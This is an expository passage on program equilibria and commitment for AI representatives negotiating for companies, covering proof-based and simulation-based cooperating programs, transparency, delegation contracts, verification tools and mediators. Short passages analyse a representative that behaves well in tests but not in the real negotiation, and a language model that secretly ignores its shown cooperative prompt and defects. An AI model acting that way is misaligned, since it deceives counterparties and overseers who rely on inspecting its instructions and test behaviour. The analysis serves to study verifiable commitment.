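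The work also corrected a claim by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's defection. They had stated that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but when *k* is large, it defects against every program. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the program finds a proof of the implication, it defects, which makes "this program cooperates" false and the implication true, whatever the other program does. By Löb's theorem, the implication is therefore provable, so the program defects. A principal could easily give this instruction in good faith, as a precaution against being exploited.

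### Partners that cooperate unconditionally

DupocBot earns 2 against a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They compare an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse. Nobody with a cold would feel obliged to return the favor by going out and infecting other people instead of staying at home. The analogy is less convincing when a principal with interests of its own has submitted the program, but the incentive to defect remains. If one company submits DupocBot and the other an unconditional cooperator, both get 2, but the first would get 3 by switching to a program that defects.

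Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. In the idealised setting without length limits, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. Critch and colleagues suggest that such programs could drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would leave unconditional defectors with fewer programs to exploit.

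The second test requires a stronger proof system than the first. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that this search fails requires assuming that the proof system is free of contradictions, since a contradictory system can prove anything. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that it is free of contradictions, so PrudentBot runs the second test in Peano Arithmetic with that assumption added as an axiom.

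A limit on proof length makes matters worse. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a PrudentBot with such a limit, but whether it cooperates with a copy of itself or with DupocBot depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that no contradiction can be proved within a given length. If the necessary proofs don't fit within the limit, PrudentBot defects against both, so for now a company that wants reliable cooperation has reason to prefer DupocBot.

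Barasz and colleagues also show that no program can do best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

### Simulation with a chance of stopping

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) introduces a program that needs no proofs:

> With a small probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program with this program as its input, and take the action it takes.

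Oesterheld calls it ε-grounded FairBot, shortened here to "the grounded program". If both companies submit it, the first program either cooperates at once or runs the second, which either cooperates at once or runs the first again, and so on. The chain reaches at least *n* simulations with probability (1 - ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as *n* grows, so the programs finish with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 - ε)/ε. If ε is 0.1, the average is 9, and the chain reaches 50 simulations in only about 1 in 200 cases.

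The last program in the chain cooperates. The program that ran it copies this action, and so does each one before it. The two representatives therefore always cooperate, even though each program cooperates unconditionally with a probability of only ε.

To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose one company submits some other program that finishes, and let *q* be the probability that it cooperates with the grounded program. It receives the same input when the grounded program simulates it as it does in the real game, so it cooperates with probability *q* in the simulation too. The grounded program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 - ε)*q*. Since cooperating costs a company 1 and gives the other 2 in the warehouse Prisoner's Dilemma, the deviating company expects

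1 + 2[ε + (1 - ε)*q*] - *q* = 1 + 2ε + (1 - 2ε)*q*

If ε is below 1/2, this increases with *q*, so the company does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. If ε is exactly 1/2, it gets 2 whatever it does. If ε is above 1/2, it does best by always defecting, which earns 1 + 2ε, more than 2. Two grounded programs are therefore an equilibrium when ε is positive and at most 1/2. The upper bound depends on the payoffs, and is 2/3 for the version of the game in Oesterheld's 2022 note, where mutual cooperation pays 3 and a lone defector gets 4.

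Unlike DupocBot, the grounded program is slightly exploitable. Against an unconditional defector it cooperates with probability ε, which reduces its company's expected payoff from 1 to 1 - ε. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer. If ε is 0.01, the loss is 0.01, but two grounded programs playing each other run 99 simulations on average.

*Robust program equilibrium* compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating without a simulation corresponds to the first round, and the opponent's action in the simulation corresponds to its previous move. Other strategies for repeated two-player games can become programs for a single game in the same way.

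Copying doesn't work quite so well in Chicken. Suppose a grounded program swerves with probability ε and otherwise copies the other program's action. If the other program dares with a small probability *x*, the grounded program responds by daring with probability (1 - ε)*x*. But the real action and the simulated one come from separate random draws, so the grounded program often dares when the other one has swerved, and swerves when the other has dared. The deviating company expects

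3 + 2ε*x* - 12(1 - ε)*x*²

which is slightly more than 3 when *x* is small enough. The gain is trivial in this case, less than 0.001 when ε is 0.1, but badly timed punishment can be a serious weakness when there are more players.

### Three or more players

If a third company joins the game, a program's decision may depend on what both of the others do. Suppose each program stops at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. It then starts 2(1 - ε) simulations on average. If ε is below 1/2, this is more than one, and the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability of ever finishing is then at most ε/(1 - ε), which is one in nine when ε is 0.1.

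A program can avoid this by picking one of the other players at random and simulating only that player's program. This is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting punishes everyone, so nobody needs to identify the culprit. But Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which it fails. Players 2 and 3 can each either give all three players 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them only by transferring 3 from that player to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2's and it defects, player 2 may have cheated or may have been punishing player 3 for cheating. Player 1's program cannot determine which of them to punish.

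Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program determine how deep its simulations will go before running any. The program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs all the players' programs on shortened versions of the list, with one or more numbers removed from the front. This gives the simulated programs lower counts, so the chain of simulations must end. The results form a history of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game, and the program chooses its action based on that history.

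Such programs finish with probability 1 with any number of players, but their average running time can be infinite because each layer of simulations multiplies the work. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so if the computer stores and reuses each result, the average running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided that choosing an action from a given history is fast.

If all the programs receive the same list, they have the same count and in effect play the same repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can then sustain any payoff profile that a lottery over outcomes can produce, provided every player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. Because the programs share the list, they can coordinate their random choices. A program can also draw private random numbers, but if it does so in a simulation, the others can detect this and punish it.

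The result no longer holds if each program has only its own random numbers. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If pirate 1 defects and the others cooperate, she takes 14 and they get nothing. A single lawyer cannot stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce an equal split and everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

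Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs each detect this in their simulations with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability at most 9/16. Pirate 1 then expects at least

- when she defects: 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 14 ≈ 11.19
- when she cooperates: 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 10 ≈ 9.44

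Her average is 3/4 × 11.19 + 1/4 × 9.44 = 10.75, which is more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. If the others respond by defecting, she still expects about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, full cooperation in this game can't be stable among programs that use each other's code only by running it. Exact-copy programs can make it stable because they detect any change to the text with certainty.

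Private random numbers are enough in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. In such games, how often a punishment occurs matters, but whether it coincides with the offence does not. The warehouse Prisoner's Dilemma and the game in which player 1 transfers 3 units are both of this kind, but Chicken is not. In the transfer game, the improved programs can sustain full cooperation if ε is below 1/6.

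### Computing cost and readable code

The time an alphabetical search takes to find a proof grows exponentially with the proof's length, so the method is too slow to use in practice. Duclaux and colleagues determined what their programs do by proving theorems about them, without running the searches. Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search is arbitrary. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they stop in a fraction of a second. Two companies could therefore agree on where to look, but the proof depends on details of both programs, so companies that write their own versions would still need a flexible search. Critch and colleagues expect that efficient proof search could eventually take less computation than simulation, since a single proof can replace a chain of runs.

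Simulation is much easier to implement than proof, and the compute it needs is predictable. A chain of nine simulations takes little compute for a short script but could take a lot if every run involves a large model working through a long negotiation.

The bigger obstacle to proofs is that many programs are hard to reason about. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas one can simulate a network without understanding it. They suggest that program games could also describe language models, with the principals' prompts as the programs. For such representatives, simulation is currently more realistic than proof.

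Simulation is also more tolerant of differences between programs. The grounded program responds in the same way to any two programs that act alike. DupocBot may treat two such programs differently, because it cooperates only when it can prove, within its limit, that the other program cooperates. This stricter requirement ensures that its principal never loses anything to a defector.

### Robust programs that cooperate with each other

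One company might submit DupocBot and the other the grounded program. Oesterheld shows that these two programs cooperate. If there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the grounded program, since it either cooperates at once or copies DupocBot. So if there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates, it does. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so both programs cooperate.

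Oesterheld also considers CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. CIMCIC can easily prove this about the grounded program without Löb's theorem, because the grounded program either cooperates at once or copies what CIMCIC does. CIMCIC also cooperates with itself and with DupocBot.

PrudentBot requires its partner to defect against an unconditional defector, but the grounded program cooperates with such a defector with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test so that the partner must defect with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 - ε, PrudentBot and the grounded program cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and the grounded program cooperates only with probability ε.

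With this change, any pair from DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the grounded program is a cooperative equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma if ε is small enough, which again means at most 1/2 with the warehouse payoffs. The proof ignores length limits, so it does not settle the open questions about a PrudentBot with a limited search.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which successful programs became more common. The populations contained eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, and the payoffs differed slightly from those in the warehouse game. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every population they simulated from a random starting mix ended in full cooperation. In some populations only DupocBot survived, while in most it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and with a program that cooperates with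 anyone who cooperates with unconditional cooperators. The result depends somewhat on which programs are available. When the simulations included ten programs, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation.

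## What must be visible and binding for an instruction to count

Program equilibria depend on each program reading the other's true text and on that same text then running. A company dealing with another firm's representative can rarely be sure of either. The other firm might show one file and run another, show only part of the file, or change it after the inspection. Economists met the same problem in studying contracts between firms and the people who act for them.

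### Open and secret contracts with agents

In *strategic delegation*, a principal gains an advantage by giving its agent different incentives from its own. Suppose the first warehouse company hires a human negotiator and pays her only for insisting on the front dock. She will dare no matter what the other side does. If the second company sees her contract, it swerves, and the first company gets 5 minus her fee.

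Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, let both players use agents and assumed that the agents' contracts are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. They showed that every efficient outcome of the original game can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with agents. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if every player's plan remains optimal at every point where that player might act, which rules out empty threats.

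Most real contracts are private, and the second company cannot base its choice on a contract it cannot see. It may dare because it expects the first company to give way. The negotiator's contract then only ensures a collapse, in which each company loses 9. The first company's best contract makes its agent play the best reply to what the second company is going to do anyway, and the first company could have played that reply itself. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) found that secret contracts do not change which outcomes can arise in Nash equilibrium. This holds if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort.

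Katz adds that these conditions typically fail, and that a secret contract can then commit an agent as a side effect. For example, a firm may have to pay its sales staff a commission to make them work hard. A customer who knows that commissions are normal can infer, without seeing the contract, that the salesperson is more eager to close the deal than the firm is.

Sometimes the other side can see that an agent is present but not what the agent's contract contains. Koçkesen and Ok (2002) illustrate this in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* with a game about dividing $6. The proposer offers the responder either $1 or $5 and keeps the rest, but if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person accepts $1, so the proposer offers $1. The responder could instead hire an agent who earns a fee only by refusing $1 or accepting $5. If the proposer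 sees this contract, he offers $5, and the responder gains as long as hiring and paying the agent costs less than $4 in total.

If the proposer can see that the responder has hired an agent but can't see the agent's instructions, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires a tough agent and the proposer offers $5. In the other, the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would assume that any agent was a soft one who accepts $1. The high offer earns the proposer $1 for certain, while the low offer earns $5 if the agent is soft and nothing if the agent is tough, so the low offer is better on average if the chance of a soft agent is above 1/5. Koçkesen and Ok consider this second equilibrium implausible. Nobody would pay for an agent who accepts $1 when they could accept it themselves, so a proposer who meets an agent should conclude that the agent is tough. Koçkesen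 and Ok extend the argument to a large class of games in which the players move in turn.

The argument applies poorly to AI representatives. It works because hiring the agent is costly and has no other purpose. A company may use an AI representative just because it is cheap and saves time, so the other side can infer little about the representative's instructions from its presence.

Showing a contract achieves nothing if the parties can secretly rewrite it. Suppose the responder shows the proposer the tough contract and the proposer offers $1 anyway. If the responder refuses, they get nothing and still have to pay the agent's fee. The responder and the agent would both do better to tear up the contract, accept the dollar and give the agent a few extra cents. A proposer who foresees this offers $1. Koçkesen and Ok therefore assume that nobody can renegotiate once the game has started.

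Open renegotiation is much less harmful. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines two competing firms whose owners can revise their managers' contracts before the final versions become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, but many more equilibria become possible, including the outcome that maximises the firms' joint profit. For AI representatives, this means the other side must see the final version of the instructions before acting.

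### Commitments seen through noise

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in how the other side observes a commitment can eliminate the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this claim with a game that resembles a market with two firms. The leader first chooses whether to expand or hold back, and the follower then yields or resists. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

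| | Yield | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| **Expand** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Hold back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, it yields when the leader expands and resists when the leader holds back. The leader therefore expands and gets 4.80 instead of 3.20. But if the follower's action were fixed, the leader would get more by holding back, so expanding helps the leader only because it makes the follower yield.

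Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will expand, it will treat a report that the leader held back as an error and yield anyway. But then the leader can hold back and collect 6.40, so the follower cannot be certain that the leader will expand. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, the leader holds back and the follower resists regardless of the report. More generally, the equilibria without randomisation in Bagwell's model are the same as if the players had moved simultaneously.

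The main reply is that players can randomise. Van Damme and Hurkens, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In this equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, the leader expands 99% of the time. A report that it has held back is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower takes it seriously and resists about half the time, which is just enough to remove the leader's gain from holding back. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996), showed that with several leaders and followers, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise approximately survives when the noise is small, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs.

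In the experiment, people behaved much as van Damme and Hurkens would predict. Huck and Müller assigned 40 students to each of three versions of the game, and each student played five rounds against different partners. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a further ten-round session it rose from 3 to 9 out of 11. Followers mostly trusted the report. Across all the sessions with noise, they resisted only 16 of the 212 times they were told the leader had expanded.

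A small cost of observation can undermine commitment as much as noise does. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, a follower who must pay even a little to observe the leader's action produces the same equilibrium payoffs in many standard games as one who cannot observe it at all. A follower who is sure what the leader has done has no reason to pay to check, so the leader has no reason to honour the commitment. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. It also keeps its value in the contest examined in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), where the second mover can choose how precise a signal to buy. Auditing a representative's code is costly too, so a company that wants its commitment to count has reason to make the audit cheap or to pay for it.

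In Chicken, noise instead adds an equilibrium that perfect visibility would rule out. Suppose the first company binds its representative to either Dare or Swerve, and the second sees this choice with a small chance of error. (Dare, Swerve) is still an equilibrium, because it would be one even if the second company saw nothing. But (Swerve, Dare) is now an equilibrium too. If the second company is convinced that the first will swerve, it will dismiss a report of Dare as a mistake and dare, so the first does best to swerve.

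Programs that condition on each other are less vulnerable. In the warehouse Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a company 1 and gives the other 2. Suppose both companies submit a conditional cooperator, and each program receives a reading of whether the other is one too. Each reading is wrong with probability ε, independently of the other. Each representative then cooperates with probability 1 - ε, and each company expects 2 - ε. A company that submits an unconditional defector expects 1 + 2ε, since the other program mistakes it for a conditional cooperator with probability ε. The conditional cooperators are stable if ε is at most 1/3.

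Program equilibria tolerate so much noise because each program's way of responding is itself visible. In Bagwell's model, the follower can ignore the report of the leader's move without being detected. But if a company submits a program that does not respond to its reading of the other side's program, the other side's reading will usually reveal this.

### Seeing only part of a program

Players cannot literally observe each other's complete strategies if every logically possible strategy is allowed. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (Wärneryd, 2014) proves this by showing that any proposed set of strategies, each with a response to every strategy in the set, is incomplete. One can always construct a new strategy that responds to each member of the set by doing the opposite of what that member does against itself. The new strategy differs from every member in at least one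 case, so it is not in the set. Program games avoid this problem by allowing only strategies expressible as suitable programs.

Wärneryd's own solution lets players condition on whatever they observe but limits what they observe. Each player learns only which of several classes the other's strategy belongs to. With two classes, A and B, a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma consists of two letters. CD, for instance, cooperates with members of class A and defects against members of class B. Whether mutual cooperation is stable depends on how the classes divide the four strategies. The first two divisions below are Wärneryd's.

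| What a player can observe about the other's strategy | Class A | Class B | Can cooperation be stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is CD | CD | CC, DC, DD | Yes |
| What it does against class A | CC, CD | DC, DD | Yes |
| Whether it treats the two classes differently | CD, DC | CC, DD | No |

The first division works like the exact-copy program. Under the second, two companies that submit CD also cooperate, although neither can tell CD from CC. A company gains nothing by switching to CC, and if it switches to DC or DD, it falls into class B and the other company's CD defects against it. A representative therefore needs to know how the other will treat a cooperator, but not whether their programs match.

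Under the third division, each company learns the class of the other's program, but this is not enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose both submit CD and cooperate. If one company switches to DC, its program now defects but stays in class A, so the other's program still cooperates and the company that switched gets 3 instead of 2. A company can gain in the same way from every other pair of strategies that would cooperate.

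Duclaux and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. In their model of *partial transparency*, a program receives a belief about the other program instead of its text. This belief is a set of probabilities for which program the other player submitted. A fixed rule, the *transparency map*, determines the belief from the program that player chose. If the map assigns probability 1 to the true program, the result is an ordinary program game. If it produces the same belief for every program, the belief gives no information about the other player's choice, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

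A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program they might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, there is another program that takes that action and produces the same belief in the opponent. The theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly the base game's Nash equilibria without randomisation.

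1. Take an equilibrium in which the programs play *a*₁ and *a*₂. Let *x* be player 1's best reply to *a*₂ in the base game.
2. Player 1 can submit a program that looks the same to player 2's program but plays *x*.
3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *a*₂.
4. Player 1 now gets the payoff of *x* against *a*₂. Since no deviation from an equilibrium is profitable, *a*₁ must already have been a best reply. The same argument applies to player 2.
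5. Conversely, programs that ignore their input can still reach any such equilibrium of the base game, as in an ordinary program game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. In Chicken, it leaves the two outcomes in which one side dares and the other swerves, so programs could no longer make turn-taking stable. How much a company knows about the other's program is therefore a poor guide to whether it can rely on that program. It might know the program's author, its size and most of its code, but not the line that determines what the program does in this game.

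A company may be allowed to test the other side's representative on sample negotiations. Duclaux and colleagues point out that such tests deter opportunism only if the representative cannot distinguish them from the real negotiation. If it can, its principal can have it behave well in every test and do anything in the real negotiation.

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation changes between no transparency and full transparency. They adapted eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including DupocBot, to work with beliefs. An adapted program works out how the original would treat each program the opponent might be. It cooperates if the programs that the original would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, its level of caution. This makes it somewhat less safe. DupocBot can't be exploited because it cooperates only if it can prove that its actual opponent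 will cooperate, whereas the adapted version can cooperate with an opponent that defects.

Transparency, *t*, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes. Duclaux and colleagues used one family of maps that tends to confuse programs that act alike and another that tends to confuse programs with similar code. In both, full cooperation appeared abruptly. With α at 0.8 and behavior-based maps, every equilibrium was mutual defection at *t* = 0.47. At *t* = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached one. More cautious programs needed more transparency. With α at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavior-based maps and 0.07 for code-based maps, and with α at 1, only full transparency was enough.

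These thresholds are specific to the eight programs and to payoffs that differ somewhat from the warehouse game's. They also require an assumption about two pairings whose outcome depends on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. It is an open question whether more transparency always helps, because transparency changes what a program does as well as what it can detect.

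### Similarity and coupling

It can be enough for each program to see a single number. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), study games in which each program observes only a score for how similar the two programs are. Duclaux and colleagues describe the program as turning this score into a probability for each action. The exact-copy program is an extreme case because it distinguishes only between identical and different programs.

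The warehouse payoffs determine how sensitive the score has to be. A company gains 0.1 by lowering its own representative's probability of cooperating by 10 percentage points, and loses 0.2 for each 10-point fall in the other representative's probability. It therefore gains nothing overall if the change makes the programs look different enough to reduce the other's probability by at least 5 points. A score that registers a stray space but misses a change in conduct would not deter the company.

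A high similarity score is also not evidence by itself that the other side is cooperative, because two unconditional defectors are perfectly alike. The score is informative only when combined with a program's own behavior. If a program cooperates with programs like itself, a high score indicates that the other program probably does the same.

In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) study a similar trade-off in systems that learn. Each player chooses a number, or parameter, instead of a program. If the companies choose θ₁ and θ₂, the first representative cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and the second with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1. The *coupling* γ measures how strongly each representative responds to the other's parameter.

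Each company then adjusts its parameter in small steps in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Suppose both parameters start near 0, so that both representatives cooperate about half the time. Raising θ₁ by a small amount δ raises the first representative's probability of cooperating by δ/4 and the second's by γδ/4. In the warehouse game, this changes the first company's payoff by

-δ/4 + 2γδ/4 = (2γ - 1)δ/4

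If γ is above 1/2, selfish learning moves towards cooperation, and if γ is below 1/2, it moves towards defection. For a general symmetric game with two actions, let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting alone and *S* for cooperating alone. Todorov and colleagues show that the threshold is

γ* = (*T* + *P* - *R* - *S*)/(*R* + *T* - *P* - *S*)

provided the denominator is positive. In their simulations of four games, learning switched direction close to this value.

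The threshold determines only the direction in which learning starts, so it doesn't tell us whether the end point is stable. Suppose each company can set its parameter anywhere from -5 to 5, both have chosen 5, and γ is 0.7. Both representatives almost always cooperate, and each company gets about 2. If the first company switches to -5, its representative cooperates only 18% of the time while the other still cooperates 82% of the time, and the first company's payoff rises to about 2.45. If γ were 1.5, the same switch would reduce its payoff to about 0.23, and no other switch would raise it above 2. Todorov and colleagues found the same contrast between these two values of γ with slightly different payoffs.

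In the basic model, coupling is part of the rules, so no company can switch it off. In a further experiment, the players learned how strongly to respond to each other along with everything else. When they started with no coupling, they did not reliably develop enough of it to cooperate. A system with access to another's parameters therefore may not learn to use that access.

### Checking code beforehand and conduct afterwards

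Even a fully visible instruction needs something to make it binding. The two broad ways to do this are to check the representative's code before the game, which establishes what it will do, and to check its conduct afterwards, so that someone can impose a penalty if it broke the agreement.

The two kinds are not interchangeable. Programs that condition on each other need the first kind, because each has to know about the other before it acts. The second kind works through deterrence, so the penalty must be large enough to outweigh the gain from a violation. In the warehouse Prisoner's Dilemma, a company whose partner cooperates gains 1 by defecting. If the chance of detection is *d*, the penalty must be at least 1/*d*, which is 2 if half of all violations go unnoticed. A threat can require a far larger penalty. For example, a company that has promised to dare even against a daring opponent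 would gain 10 by backing down, so the penalty must be at least 10/*d*.

Checks on conduct also miss some kinds of instruction. If an agreement requires a representative to cooperate with probability 0.6, a single defection does not prove a violation. If a threat succeeds, it never has to be carried out, so nobody learns whether the representative would have done so. Inspecting the code can reveal both the probability of cooperation and what the representative would do if the threat failed.

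Courts mainly check conduct. They can compare a representative's actions with a signed agreement, demand records, and award damages, but they need an identifiable defendant within their reach and a violation that someone can prove. They also won't enforce every agreement. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, notes that a kidnapper could hardly have a lawyer draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if the ransom doesn't arrive.

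Reputation works without a court as long as future partners can observe how a company's representatives have behaved. But a good record is weakest as evidence when the stakes are highest. Leskelä points out that if the stakes rise over time, most agents would behave honestly while they are low, whatever they intend to do later. A company might keep a hundred small promises, then break a large one because it gains more from doing so than from all its future business.

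A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Anyone can read its code, and the network runs it automatically, so neither party can secretly replace it. It can hold a deposit and pay it out when a condition is met. But it can only verify what is recorded on the ledger, such as whether a payment arrived. For anything else, such as whether a company repaired a warehouse roof, it depends on someone's report.

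*Attested hardware* lets a remote party check what software a processor has loaded. A protected part of the processor computes and signs a cryptographic fingerprint of that software, which the remote party can compare with that of the agreed program. This guards against a company showing one file and running another, as long as the chip is sound and the other side trusts its maker. The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the representative's behavior, including the model, its instructions and its tools. The representative's outputs must also take effect directly. Otherwise, a company could run the agreed program on the attested chip, ignore the result, and send its real decisions from another machine.

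A fingerprint is useful even without special hardware. A company can publish one before the game and reveal the program afterwards, and anyone can then check that the two match. This exposes a change made to the file after the fingerprint was published, but only once the game is over and the other program can no longer respond.

If the parties cannot understand each other's systems, they could pay a more capable system to do it for them. Leskelä imagines an *arbitrator*, built jointly so that no party can bias it, that judges whether each side intends to keep its commitments. The arbitrator could cost more than the parties gain from the agreements it makes possible. A cheaper alternative is a chain of trust. If A and B can verify each other because they share many components, and B and C trust each other because of a shared history, then A and C can deal with each other through B.

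Simple automatic devices are easier to verify than intelligent agents, but they handle unexpected situations badly. Leskelä gives the example of Soviet nuclear control systems that were presumably designed to retaliate based on sensor input alone. In the history of nuclear deterrence, unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches. The Soviet Union also told outsiders little about its system, which removed much of its value as a deterrent because a device can't deter people who don't know about it.

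Cooperative commitments have one advantage over threats, because verifying a commitment often requires the other side's help. A company that expects to benefit from a promise has good reason to examine it, while the target of a threat would rather not. Leskelä concludes that it may be much easier for systems to commit to cooperation than to extortion, though simple destructive devices are an exception.

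### Representatives that do not follow their instructions

All these checks are worthless if the instructions do not determine what the representative does. A conventional program avoids this problem because the computer executes the same text the other side reads. A language model receives its instructions as a prompt, which it may misread, override or be persuaded to abandon, and such models do sometimes break contracts.

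Suppose the first warehouse company promises that its representative will cooperate if the second company binds its own to cooperate. The promise is sincere and public, but the representative keeps it only with probability *f* and otherwise defects. The second company expects 2*f* if it complies and can get 1 by refusing, so it refuses if *f* is below 1/2. The first company is then no better off than if it had promised nothing.

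Unreliability is worse when the other side cannot measure it. Suppose both companies show each other the same cooperative prompt, but neither can tell how faithfully the other's model follows it. Either company could then use a model that ignores the prompt and defects. The other representative would see the same prompt and still cooperate, so the defecting company would get 3 instead of 2. Because this deviation is undetectable, mutual defection is the only stable outcome without randomisation, by the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues. A company therefore benefits from being able to prove that its representative follows its prompt.

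Delegating to another agent does not by itself make a commitment credible. Leskelä, following Oesterheld and Conitzer, notes that the process that commits the delegate to its new incentives must already be credible. If the delegate is as complex and opaque as its principal, the other side has little more reason to trust it than to trust the principal. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation, in a way the other side can observe, though someone would still have to enforce whatever it agrees to.

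Limiting what the representative can do is more dependable than limiting what it is told to do. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues) gives the example of an airline that posts a limited menu of options on its website and so commits itself not to discuss others. Similarly, a buyer whose board has authorised only $16,000 cannot offer more. A company can give its AI representative an account with a fixed spending limit, or have a short, readable program block any action that the agreement forbids. The other side then has to verify only the limit or the program, not the model.

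This works best for simple prohibitions. A spending limit can stop a representative from paying too much, but it cannot make the representative bargain in good faith or judge whether the other side has done so. The short program also has to control every way the representative can act, because a representative that can open a second account can avoid the limit on the first.

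## Mediators and contracts between principals

Two companies that cannot inspect each other's representatives can still make binding joint commitments through a third party. A *mediator* acts in place of the representative of each company that delegates to it. A *contract* leaves the representatives in charge but makes one company pay the other if the representatives act in certain ways. The mediator must be reliable, and the contract needs a court or another enforcer, but neither company has to understand the other's code.

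### Delegating to a mediator

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, study mediators that follow a fixed, published plan. The plan specifies what the mediator will do for each group of players that might delegate, and it can include random choices made jointly for several players. Nobody has to delegate, and a player who stays out can take any action in the base game. An outcome is a *mediated equilibrium* if some plan produces it when everyone delegates and no player would gain by being the only one to stay out.

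For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, describes a simple plan. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that player. With the warehouse payoffs, the game becomes:

| | Delegate | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
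| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is *weakly dominant*, meaning that it is never worse than any other action and is sometimes better. It earns more than cooperating whatever the other company does. Compared with defecting, it earns 2 instead of 1 if the other company delegates, and the same otherwise.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a company facing a defector gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. The equilibrium is fragile, since even a small chance that the other company will delegate makes delegating the better choice. But a fee can make it robust. If the mediator charges every client 0.2, a company that expects the other to either delegate or defect should delegate only if it thinks the probability of delegation is above 0.2. A mediator that charges only when both companies delegate avoids this problem, as long as the fee is below 1.

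The plan has much the same effect as the exact-copy program, but the companies have to pick the same mediator instead of matching program texts. If they hire different mediators, each mediator has only one client and defects.

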